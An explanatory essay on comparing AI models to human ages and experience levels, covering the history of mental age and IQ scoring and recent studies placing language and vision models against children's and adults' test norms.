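# Cognitive Age as a Measure of AI Progress: The Case For and Against Comparing Models to Human Ages and Experience Levels

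## What does it mean to give an AI model a human age?

People often describe progress in artificial intelligence by comparing a model to a human at some stage of life, such as a preschooler, a high schooler, an intern, or a worker with ten years of experience. "Cognitive age" is a label for all such comparisons. There is no agreed metric for it, and the comparisons rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

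One of the best-known human ages given to an AI model comes from the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who reported in early 2023 that OpenAI's language model davinci-003 performed at the level of a nine-year-old. Discover's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* brought the figure to a wide public. The test consisted of false-belief tasks, short stories in which a character believes something untrue and the test taker has to work out what the character will think or do. Kosinski's later, published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, used a stricter rule under which a model had to get eight scenarios right to earn credit for a single task. Davinci-003 then solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 75%, which Kosinski matched to six-year-olds. The stronger model was given a lower age than the weaker one had originally received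 because the test and its scoring had changed.

In a narrow sense, "davinci-003 performs like a nine-year-old" is true if the model and a group of nine-year-olds take the same test under the same conditions and get about the same score. Kosinski took the children's results from past studies, so even this held only roughly. But most people who hear the sentence take it more broadly, to mean that the model would handle other tasks about as well as a nine-year-old does. That claim needs much more evidence, because a score that correlates with many other abilities in children may correlate with none of them in a machine.

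### Four claims that sound alike

Kosinski's figure is a developmental age, which means that the model scores like a typical child of that age. It comes from comparing the model's test scores with those of children of known ages. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for visual skills. Its benchmark has 388 questions about pictures, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the odd one out, and is scored by the percentage of correct answers. It is meant to test the kind of seeing that children master with little or no help from language. Eighty children of different ages took a shorter version, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Most of the leading models of late 2025 scored below the average three-year-old. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, beat the three-year-olds and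 trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. This is decent evidence because it uses real children's scores, but eighty children spread over ages three to twelve leave few at each age, so the best model's age can't be placed much more precisely than between three and six.

Describing a model by school stage usually rests on much less evidence than giving it a developmental age, although the two sound similar. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. In June 2024, Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, had called GPT-3 "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 more like a smart high schooler, Digital Trends reported. The two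 executives' descriptions of GPT-3 were more than ten years apart, and neither executive cited a test in those remarks.

Better evidence that a model has reached a school stage would be its results on the exams that students at that stage sit, with the model and the students marked the same way. Even this comparison is difficult at PhD level. A doctorate shows that someone has studied one field in depth, after several rounds of selection. Altman described an expert "in any topic", and no such group of people exists to compare a model with.

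Career-stage comparisons liken a model to an intern, a junior or a senior based on the work it can do, rather than the exams it can pass. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither the definition nor the evidence compares the system with human interns. The evidence consists of usage records and success rates on tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave to the company's agents. In over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person stepped in at least once. Human interns may well need help as often, but that would have to be measured.

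*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a direct comparison between accountants and an AI model. Mercor, an AI data company, hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience, called them "junior", and had them work through four month-end closes, which involved finding figures in a company's files. They scored about 37% on average. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took under ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The task writers had designed the tasks to trip up models, with hidden traps that compound, and had expected only 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The setting also had no colleagues to ask or clients to talk to. The study is strong evidence that the model beats these accountants at careful searching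 through files, but Barton says explicitly that this is only part of an accountant's job.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, provides a useful checklist for such claims. It covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. Barton's account includes most of these details, but Altman's remark includes none.

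A claim about a model's amount of experience describes what went into the model and need not involve a test. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company, described this as "100 human lifetimes of experience every single day", assuming that a person needs 12,000 hours to become a professional. His figure is consistent with that assumption, since 180 years is about 1.58 million hours, or 131 times 12,000. But if a lifetime means eighty years, the same day of training comes to a little over two lifetimes.

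The evidence for such a claim is a training log, which can be very solid but doesn't measure how good the player is. By April 2019 the system had played for about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI, and it was world class with 17 of the game's characters. When the team tried to expand the pool to 25, the system did not reach professional level in time. A human professional reaches that level after 12,000 hours, which is less than a year and a half of non-stop play. By that comparison, the 45,000 years mostly measure how slowly the system learned, and OpenAI itself listed reducing the amount of experience needed as a next challenge for the field.

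### Why people want a human measure

People who have never seen the BabyVision test can't interpret a score of 49.7, but they can easily understand "worse than a six-year-old." *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to keep comparing AI with people, since policy-makers and the public already have an intuition about what humans can and cannot do. The risk is that readers may also apply what they know about six-year-olds to abilities the test didn't measure.

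Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. They examined 60 widely used language benchmarks and found that nearly half showed saturation, the older ones more often. When a new test replaces a saturated one, newspaper readers have to learn another name, and scores start low again, as if the models had become worse. Expressing results as a human age only partly avoids this problem. Six-year-olds stay much the same from one year to the next, but as Romero and colleagues point out, a human score on the old test is of little use once a harder test replaces it, so people have to be tested again.

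Comparing a model to a worker at some level of experience can help people decide what work to give it. A manager who hears "junior accountant" knows roughly what to delegate and how closely to check it. But a job title covers many abilities, and a model given that title may lack basic ones that an employer can normally count on in a human junior, like noticing that an instruction makes no sense and going to ask. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, warns that tests of mental abilities are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work.

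### Norm groups, scales and profiles

A norm group is the set of people whose scores are used to interpret a test result. On the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, for example, a ten-year-old is compared with other children of about ten, so the same number of right answers can be a high score at six and a low one at sixteen. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. The agents take ten subtests in a web browser, and age tables convert each raw score into a scaled score. The scaled scores are combined into four indexes and an overall IQ. One weakness is that the team wrote its own tasks, because the Wechsler items are protected, while established tables presumably come from children who answered different questions.

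"Human level" also depends on a norm group, and researchers don't agree on which one to use. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world population, which nobody has tested, so they ask a language model to estimate its results from those of the groups that were tested. The same answers could place a model above average in one of these groups and below average in another.

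The claims an age comparison can support also depend on whether its scale is ordinal or interval. An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the distances between them. High school, college and doctorate come in order, for example, but the two steps between them aren't necessarily equal. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. An ordinal scale is enough to call a new model more advanced than an old one, but saying that models gain three years of age with every release requires an interval scale.

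Finally, a model can be far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images in 30 disciplines, but they measured 49.7% on BabyVision, where adults average 94.1%. One could give the model the age of a college student based on the first score or of a preschooler based on the second, but the average of those ages would fit neither result. To avoid this problem, Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single number with separate ratings on ten faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, each based on the percentage of people the system outperforms.

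### Four assumptions

Test results can be converted into a single age that means what people take it to mean only if ability can be measured on one scale, people move up that scale as they get older, models move up the same scale, and a year represents the same amount of ability at every point on it.

There is more support for a single line than the example of Gemini suggests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found that models that did well on one generally did well on the others. Among the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, a single summary number accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40–60% for people taking batteries of mental tests. But Krakauer notes that much of this could reflect the passage of time, since later models are better at everything than early ones. The five benchmarks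 also cover only general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, so a weakness in basic vision wouldn't show up. The pattern may also be weakening. On a similar set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released since September 2024, though the second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

Children's scores rise with age on most tests, but this pattern ends somewhere in early adulthood. A fifty-year-old may well do worse on a school mathematics question than a fifteen-year-old. When Romero and colleagues ask their language model to estimate the world population's scores, they instruct it to allow for forgetting after school and for cognitive decline. Beyond early adulthood, comparisons use school and career stages instead of age, and these reflect training and selection more than years lived.

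Evidence is mixed on the assumption that models develop along the same path as humans. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which models' internal representations of language matched child-like features earlier in training and, later, features that researchers can identify only in the adult brain. Romero and colleagues add that humans and AI systems tend to fail on the same items, provided one has a good measure of difficulty. But models gain some abilities in a different order. Infants follow moving objects with their eyes well before they talk, whereas models could answer college-level questions while they still lost track of a line where it crossed another. Chen and colleagues call this an "inverted profile of competence". Similar output doesn't settle the question either. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of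 LLMs* (2026) found that larger and newer models tended to write text that earned higher ratings on a scale of human psychological development, but the researchers declined to conclude that the models have developmental stages in the human sense.

Measuring ability in years also assumes that a year always represents the same amount of progress. The psychologists who first calculated mental ages for children ran into trouble with this assumption, and some AI evaluators now avoid it by measuring the length of tasks in hours. BabyVision's figures show the problem. Children's scores rise from about 40% at age three to about 90% at age twelve, or between five and six points a year. Adults average 94.1%, but on the full version of the test, so the comparison is rough. A model that improves from 50% to 55% has therefore aged by about a year, while one that improves from 90% to 94% has gone from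 age twelve to any adult age.

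## How is mental age calculated, and why did psychologists replace it?

The practice of expressing ability as an age began with an administrative problem in French schools. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction set up a commission on the teaching of children who could not keep up with ordinary lessons. The commission decided that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but didn't specify what it should contain. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon set out to devise one. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), the English edition of their papers, they complained that doctors judged such children by general impression and contradicted one another. One child arrived at an institution with four certificates that gave the diagnosis as "imbecile", "idiot", "feeble-minded" and "degenerate", all medical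 terms of the time.

Binet and Simon's 1905 tests were ordered from easy to hard but not assigned to ages. In 1908 they sorted their tests by the age at which most children pass them, from three to thirteen. The tests for age four include naming a key, a knife and a penny, and pointing to the longer of two lines. Those for age seven include copying a diamond and counting thirteen coins, and those for age twelve include finding three rhymes for a word within a minute. Some materials were used at several ages. When shown a picture of a man and a boy with a cart, a typical three-year-old lists the things in it, a seven-year-old describes what the people are doing, and a twelve-year-old guesses at the story, such as that the family is leaving without paying the rent.

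Binet and Simon assigned tests to ages by trying them on children. One puzzle was to fit two triangles together into a rectangle. Only a third of the four-year-olds could solve it, while barely one in twelve five-year-olds failed, so the puzzle went into the set for age five.

### From answers to an age

Children don't usually pass every test up to a certain age and fail all the later ones. When ten nine-year-olds took five tests for their own age, they passed 44 times out of 50. On the tests for ten-year-olds, they passed 36 times out of 50, and different children failed different tests. Binet and Simon therefore needed a rule for turning each child's mix of passes and failures into one number.

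Binet and Simon's 1908 rule started from the highest age at which the child passed all the tests, or all but one. It added one year if the child had passed at least five tests above that level, or two years for at least ten. In 1911 Binet revised the scale so that most ages had exactly five tests, and counted each pass above the starting age as a fifth of a year. His example is an eight-year-old who passes all the tests for age six, then two for age seven, three for eight, two for nine and one for ten. With eight passes above the starting age, the child has a mental age of 6 + 8/5 = 7.6 years.

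Under the 1908 rule, the same answers would give a mental age of exactly 7. The child would start at six and gain one year for the eight extra passes, because a second year requires ten. Binet and Simon called expressions such as "the intelligence of a child of seven" arbitrary and warned that a different rule would have led to quite different results. Binet added that the decimal deserved little confidence, since it changed noticeably when the same child retook the tests.

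The age assigned to a test could also change. In 1911, Binet decided that the tests for twelve-year-olds were too hard and moved all five to age fifteen. Finding three rhymes in a minute therefore indicated a mental age of twelve in the 1908 version and fifteen in the 1911 version.

Some of this instability came from the choice of children. For the 1908 scale, Binet and Simon had used only pupils in the normal class for their age. Binet's colleagues later tested unselected pupils in poor districts of Paris and found some three or more years ahead or behind. A school director in the richest district tested seven or eight children and found some four or even five years ahead. The Paris questions and age norms also worked poorly when Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, tried them on Californian schoolchildren, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Early and Modern Tests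 of Mental Abilities*. He had to write new questions and establish new norms.

### The intelligence quotient

A mental age says little about a child until one also knows how old the child is. Binet compared the two ages by subtraction, so that a child of nine with a mental age of eight was one year behind. But a year's delay is serious in a three-year-old and minor in a ten-year-old. The German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing instead of subtracting, as Kovacs and Pléh (2023), in *William Stern*, recount. American psychologists multiplied the result by 100 to remove the decimals:

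IQ = 100 × mental age / chronological age

An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 100 × 10/8 = 125. To keep that IQ, the child needs a mental age that is further ahead of their actual age every year. At twelve, it has to be fifteen, a lead of three years instead of two.

The average child has an IQ of 100 at every age only because the test makers designed the scale that way. The first draft of Terman's scale was too hard at some ages and too easy at others. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale* reports that it took three rounds of revision and rescoring to bring the median close to 100 for unselected children at each age from four to fourteen. The German psychologist Wilhelm Peters therefore argued that the steady average resulted from how people built the scale and proved nothing about how children develop.

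Stern accepted this point about averages in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (Stern, 1925), but he thought Peters had missed the more interesting question of whether the same child would keep the same IQ from year to year. Rearranging the tests could not guarantee that. Stern cited American retests in which about half of the children's scores stayed within five points of the earlier result, and the chance of a change of fifteen points or more was about one in twenty. The quotient therefore predicted something about a child, even though its unit was partly a convention.

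### Two definitions that disagree

In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that psychologists should give up mental age altogether. He pointed out that people were using the term in two senses. Usually the mental age for a score is the age at which that score is the average. But the term can also mean the average age of everyone who got that score. The two definitions give different numbers.

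Suppose nine children take a test. The three eight-year-olds score 10, 20 and 30, the three nine-year-olds score 20, 30 and 40, and the three ten-year-olds score 30, 40 and 50. The averages for the three ages are 20, 30 and 40.

| Score | Age at which this score is the average | Average age of the children who got this score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 | 10 | 9.5 |

Ten-year-olds score 40 on average, so by the usual definition a score of 40 means a mental age of ten. Another definition uses the average age of the children who scored 40. One is nine and the other is ten, so it gives a mental age of 9.5. The nine-year-old's IQ is 111 by the first definition and 106 by the second.

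The gap arises because age and score don't correlate perfectly. Some nine-year-olds do as well as the average ten-year-old, and they lower the average age of children with that score. Slower eleven-year-olds would raise it, but the sample included none. If three eleven-year-olds joined the group and scored 40, 50 and 60, the average age of the children with 40 points would rise to ten. A mental age based on the average age of children with a given score therefore changes with the mix of ages in the sample, even when no child's performance has changed.

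Psychologists could easily fix this fault by agreeing on one definition. Thurstone accepted this and thought the usual definition was more useful, since testers nearly always know a child's age already and do not need to estimate it from a score. His main objection was that both definitions fail for adults.

### A year is not a fixed amount, and the scale runs out

Children's scores tend to grow more slowly as they get older, so a year of mental age, like a year on BabyVision, is not a constant unit. For example, the average score on a test might be 20 at age six and 30 at seven, but 60 at thirteen and 62 at fourteen. Two lucky guesses would then add about two and a half months to a six-year-old's mental age and a full year to a thirteen-year-old's.

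Peters took slowing scores as a sign that mental development itself slows down. Stern thought nobody could know this. He argued that older children show little progress on a single kind of test because it has become too easy for them, while they acquire abilities it doesn't cover, like understanding abstract concepts. Since he believed no absolute measure of development existed, he considered it meaningless to claim that children advance less between ten and eleven than between six and seven, or that they advance by the same amount. He called the equal steps of the scale merely a methodical device. Stern's position is a bigger problem for mental age than Peters's, because psychologists can correct the scale if they know how growth slows, but they can't know that without an independent measure of growth.

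Mental age has a more obvious problem when applied to adults. According to *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017), average scores on these tests stop rising somewhere between the ages of 14 and 18. If they level off at 16, the average 40-year-old gets the same score as the average 16-year-old, so that score corresponds to a mental age of 16, 40 and every age in between. Thurstone suggested that anyone determined to keep the term could choose the lowest of these ages, but then nobody can have a mental age of 35. Someone who scores above the adult average has no mental age, because that score isn't typical of any age.

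Using the average age of the people who got the score doesn't help either. People who get the average adult score may be any age from their teens to old age. Their average age might be 35, but that number would depend on how many people of each age the tester recruited, and it wouldn't measure their ability.

The same problem affects the quotient. If an average adult has a mental age of 16, dividing by real age gives an IQ of 100 at 16, 50 at 32 and 25 at 64. Terman avoided this by treating everyone over 16 as 16, so an 18-year-old and a 60-year-old man with a mental age of 12 would both have an IQ of 75. His scale also included "superior adult" tests worth six months each, which allowed a very able person to reach a mental age of 19.5. The arithmetic worked, but a mental age of 19.5 no longer meant the performance of a typical person of that age.

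The confusion spread beyond psychology after the US Army tested its recruits in the First World War, and people began to repeat that the average American adult had a mental age of 12 or 13. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the claim in the *New Republic*. In Thurstone's summary, Lippmann argued that the Army's results were at least as good a basis for age norms as the few hundred tests of schoolchildren behind the existing scale. If a large sample of adults scores below a scale's "adult" level, the more likely explanation is that the level is set too high, since adults can't on average fall short of the average adult.

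### Scores that compare people of the same age

Thurstone proposed replacing mental age with a person's rank among people of the same age. A child at the 70th percentile, for example, did better than 70% of children that age. For statistical work, he suggested reporting how many standard deviations a score is from the average. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.

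The psychologist David Wechsler built this idea into the tests that came to dominate the field. He described the first intelligence scale made specifically for adults in *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (Wechsler, 1939). Most of the tests that psychologists had been using on adults had no norms for anyone over 18. On the modern Wechsler scales the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, as the reference entry *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* explains. The calculation takes two steps:

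z = (raw score − average for the person's age) / standard deviation for that age

S = 100 + 15z

Here S is the reported IQ. Solving the second line for z gives z = (S − 100)/15, so an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average for one's age. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of people score higher.

The same test answers can produce different IQs under the two methods. Suppose that eight-year-olds average 40 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and that ten-year-olds average 50. An eight-year-old who scores 50 has a mental age of ten and a quotient of 125. On Wechsler's method, z is (50 − 40)/10 = 1, so the child's IQ is 115, higher than about 84% of eight-year-olds. If the eight-year-olds' scores were closer together, with a standard deviation of 5, a score of 50 would be much rarer and the child's IQ would be 130. The old quotient would still be 125, because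 it does not depend on how common it is to be two years ahead.

This removes the problem with adults. A forty-year-old who does as well as the average forty-year-old gets 100, and one who does much better can get 130 or 140, so there is no need to define a mental age of 40. It also doesn't require a year to represent the same amount of ability at six and at thirteen, because each person's score depends only on how they compare with people of the same age.

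Unlike mental age, an IQ score based on comparison with people of the same age does not show growth. A child who is average at six and still average at twelve has an IQ of 100 both times, despite having learned to do long division and write essays in the meantime. The score also hides decline in old age, since a seventy-five-year-old and a twenty-five-year-old can both have an IQ of 100 although the older person answered fewer questions correctly. The method also requires a comparison group of the same age, which an AI model lacks because it has no age.

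Researchers who want to see both growth and rank have to report more than one number. The National Center for Health Statistics did this for a representative sample of American children aged six to eleven in *Intellectual Development of Children as Measured by the Wechsler Intelligence Scale*. The report gives raw scores on two of Wechsler's subtests, which readers can compare across ages, and IQs, which rank children of the same age.

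Replacing years with standard deviations also fails to produce a unit that stays the same size throughout childhood. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone criticised test makers who used the spread of scores at one age as a fixed unit for a scale covering several ages, and showed that the spread changes with age. A 15-point IQ gap therefore describes a difference in rank among children of the same age, and gives no reason to think that the underlying difference in ability is the same size at six and at twelve.

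Deviation scores also don't solve the problem of reducing many abilities to one number. Stern came to dislike how people used the quotient he had invented. According to Kovacs and Pléh, he argued against relying on a single total because two people with the same IQ usually have quite different strengths and weaknesses. He accepted that an IQ might serve as a first rough approximation, but held that anyone who stopped there "leaves off where psychology should begin".

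### Age and grade equivalents today

Mental age is still used under the name "age-equivalent score", which is the age at which a given test score is typical. This is the usual definition of mental age applied to any test, including tests of vocabulary or reading. A grade-equivalent score uses years of school instead of age, and both scores are easy to misunderstand in the same way.

A nine-year-old in fourth grade can get a grade equivalent of 8 in mathematics without knowing any eighth-grade mathematics, because the score comes from a fourth-grade test. Suppose the test has 40 questions on multiplication, division and simple fractions. The average fourth-grader gets 25 right, an average eighth-grader would get 37, and the nine-year-old gets 37. The score shows that this child makes as few mistakes on fourth-grade work as a typical eighth-grader does. It doesn't show that the child could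 move into an eighth-grade class, as the parents might reasonably conclude, because the test included no algebra. In some cases no eighth-grader has taken the fourth-grade test, and the publisher has estimated the eighth-grade average by extending a curve through the results of younger pupils.

Grade equivalents also exaggerate small differences. If seventh-graders would average 36 on this test and eighth-graders 37, then one careless mistake lowers the child's grade equivalent by a whole year.

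The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three American professional associations, tell test makers to warn users when a particular misreading of a score is likely. The 1999 edition used grade equivalents as its example, asking publishers to make clear that these scores don't set a standard for how much a pupil should grow in a year, and that about half of the norm group falls below grade level by definition. The second warning matters because "below grade level" sounds like a failure to reach a required standard, but here it only means below the middle of the norm group. The 2014 edition keeps the general duty to warn.

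Binet and Simon had already noticed another weakness of age equivalents, which is that children with the same mental age can still differ in their knowledge and abilities. They described a boy of ten and a half with a mental age of seven who, when shown a picture, listed the objects in it, as very young children do. But his list was far longer and more detailed than a young child's, because he had lived longer and knew more words.

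Anderson builds a theory on observations of this kind, citing older studies which found that children of different IQs but the same mental age had different cognitive strengths and weaknesses. In his view, children improve with age mostly by getting better at controlling their thinking, for example by holding back a wrong response, whereas children of the same age differ mostly in how fast they process information. If so, a bright eight-year-old and an average ten-year-old can reach the same score for different reasons. The theory is disputed because researchers disagree about whether the simple reaction tasks behind it measure processing speed. But the finding about matched children doesn't depend on the theory, and it shows that an equal mental age is weak evidence of equal abilities.

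Age and grade equivalents still appear in test reports, usually next to a percentile or a standard score. They remain useful because parents find an age easier to understand than "1.5 standard deviations below the mean", and because an age can show progress that a ranking hides. A child with a mental age of four at six and of five at eight has learned a good deal in those two years but has fallen further behind other children, so a score based on rank would go down. A teacher or speech therapist checking whether the child is learning at all needs to see the gain.

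Schools also sort children by age, which makes years a natural unit for deciding where a child belongs. Binet and Simon describe Germaine, an eleven-year-old whose family had moved from Paris to a nearby town. The head of a local school rejected her, saying the school was full, but the real reason was that her reading and arithmetic were about three years behind. Binet and Simon tested her and found her intelligence barely a year behind, which suggested that she had missed out on teaching and didn't belong in a special class. A mental age accurate to within a year or so was enough for that decision.

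Thurstone did not object to saying that a particular eight-year-old is as bright as the average ten-year-old, but he wanted testers to establish this by looking up the child's score in the norms for both ages. If the score is at the 70th percentile among eight-year-olds and the 50th among ten-year-olds, for example, a tester can report both facts without treating the two-year difference as an amount of intelligence.

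## How old do AI models appear on tests made for children?

For more than a decade, researchers have used children's test norms to convert machines' scores into ages. The resulting ages range from below three to above sixteen. In a 2026 study, a single AI model scored far below the average seven-year-old in one ability and far above the average sixteen-year-old in another.

### Early systems

ConceptNet 4 is a database of everyday facts, for example that people use knives to cut food. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test For Young Children*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave it the verbal part of Wechsler's test for preschoolers. The database couldn't process a question like "Why do we shake hands?" directly, so the team wrote short programs to translate the questions. ConceptNet's total was average for a four-year-old and below average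 for children of five to seven. It did best on vocabulary and on naming what two things have in common, and badly on the questions that need the most common sense. Because the results were uneven, the researchers rejected the conclusion that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old.

*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) scored search engines and voice assistants on the same 100-point scale as people. Google scored 47.3 and Apple's Siri 23.9, while a six-year-old scored 55.5 and an eighteen-year-old 97. The test gave points for taking in and producing text, sound and pictures as well as for knowledge and reasoning, so a service could score below a six-year-old partly because it couldn't produce pictures. Experts decided how much each part counted.

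In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) adapted classic experiments from developmental psychology for LaMDA, a Google language model. LaMDA's answers resembled children's on questions of social understanding but were very different on objects and actions, on working out what other people believe, and especially on cause and effect. The researchers suggested that a model can learn a good deal about social life from text, whereas children may learn about causes by trying things out. They did not try to combine the results into a single age.

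### Stories about false beliefs

Kosinski's false-belief tests date from the same year. They first placed davinci-003 at age nine and later placed the stronger GPT-4 at age six. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it and reads the label. The right answer is that Sam expects chocolate. Davinci-003 solved 93% of such tasks in the first version of the study.

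The psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details in these stories. In one version, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. The model still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate. This suggests that it had learned how such stories usually go but wasn't keeping track of what Sam could see.

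Each task in Kosinski's published version has eight stories: a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model must get all eight right to pass, so one that always assumes the character is mistaken now fails. This rule also accounts for some of davinci-003's drop from 93% to 20%, since a model that gets each story right 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all eight only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. The children in earlier studies didn't have to meet this rule, so the age of six may be too low for GPT-4.

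*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn et al., 2023) avoided that problem by giving the same tasks to children and models. It tested 37 children aged seven and eight, 36 aged nine and ten, and 11 language models. The tasks included rewritten false-belief stories, non-literal language, and beliefs about other people's beliefs. OpenAI's GPT models that were further trained to follow instructions often beat the children. Models trained only to continue text mostly failed, even with specially designed prompts. A model's apparent age on these tests therefore depends heavily on whether its developers trained it to follow instructions.

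*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with adults. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and on recognising hints, but did worse at recognising a faux pas. Its answers to follow-up questions suggested that it often interpreted the situation correctly but avoided committing to an answer. A low score can therefore result from caution, which the test wasn't designed to measure.

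### Have the models seen the questions before?

Language models train on a large share of the public internet, including psychology papers that print false-belief stories with the correct answers. A model may answer a test question from memory if the question or a close copy appeared in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Similarly, a child who has practised the actual questions will score too high for a fair comparison with the test's norms.

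Writing new questions, as both Kosinski and van Duijn's team did, helps avoid contamination until someone publishes them. Ullman's altered stories are a stronger check, since a model that relies on the familiar story will give the wrong answer. But a lower score on an altered question doesn't prove contamination, because the new version may be harder. Giving both versions to children can test this. If their scores drop as much as the model's, the altered version is probably harder, which would explain the model's lower score.

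Computer programs can also generate new questions for every test. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this for KidGym, a set of twelve small picture games inspired by Wechsler's preschool scale. In one game, the player puts items into baskets of the right colour. Even its easiest level has more than 100 trillion possible starting positions, so a model can't have memorised the ones it gets. The model may still have practised similar games, just as some children have done more jigsaws than others.

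The items in BabyVision, the picture test on which most leading models of late 2025 scored below the average three-year-old, are less well protected from ending up in training data. Chen and colleagues began with about 100 example pictures, chosen using children's textbooks and standard vision tests, and searched the web for similar ones. Annotators then wrote the questions and answers. The first models tested may have been trained on some of the pictures but are unlikely to have been trained on the questions. The team has since put the benchmark online, so later models may have been trained on both.

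Practice on similar puzzles can raise a model's score even if no test question leaks. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 additional puzzles to study the effect of such training, and any AI company could do the same. A model whose score rises after this practice has become better at those puzzles. A child with the same score has usually spent years looking at and handling things, so the score is a better guide to how the child will do on other visual tasks.

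### Puzzles made of pictures

KidGym's human baseline comes from students aged 20 to 25, at least 30 for each game and level, who got between 92% and 100% right. Because no children took the test, KidGym can show that a model is worse than young adults at a game, but it can't give the model an age. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

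In two of the games, the player chooses the piece that completes a picture. When the picture was of an animal, the best model chose correctly 83% of the time at the easiest level. The best model managed only 30% when the picture was an abstract pattern of blocks, where guessing would give 25%. The students made no mistakes in either game. The models apparently did much better when they could name what was missing, such as the head of a goldfish.

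Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for models' mistakes on BabyVision. They think models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose details that are hard to put into words, like the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to bins, and the task is to find the bin for each piece. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described its route along one line in detail, but it switched to a different line at a crossing and ended up at the wrong bin.

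The models tested on KidGym also found counting hard. The player must collect an exact number of items from piles of one to three. The best model succeeded 72% of the time at the easiest level, and models often failed because they mistook a small pile for a single object. Models did worse when a task combined two demands. GPT-5 solved 97% of the easiest mazes, but only 62% when it also had to remember where the diamond was.

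Even "vision" covers abilities at very different levels. On BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83% on one type of line-following puzzle and 21% on counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, where adults scored 100%. The children's data can't support a separate age for each skill. The full test has 22 types of puzzle, but the children took a 20-question version, which had to fit into one 45-minute lesson. Each question on that version is worth five percentage points, about as much as the children's average rises in a year. The children also all came from one school.

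### Changing how the test is given

Psychologists give children's tests according to a script, because a child who gets a hint or extra time can't be fairly compared with the norms. Researchers have no agreed script for testing AI models, and seemingly minor choices in how a test is given can change a model's score by more than a child's score changes over several years.

Image resolution is one such choice. Ye and colleagues ran the easiest counting game at three resolutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14% at the lowest, 54% at the standard one and 79% at the highest. People had no trouble with the standard images, so those contained the necessary information. Higher resolution didn't help GPT-4o, which scored zero at all three.

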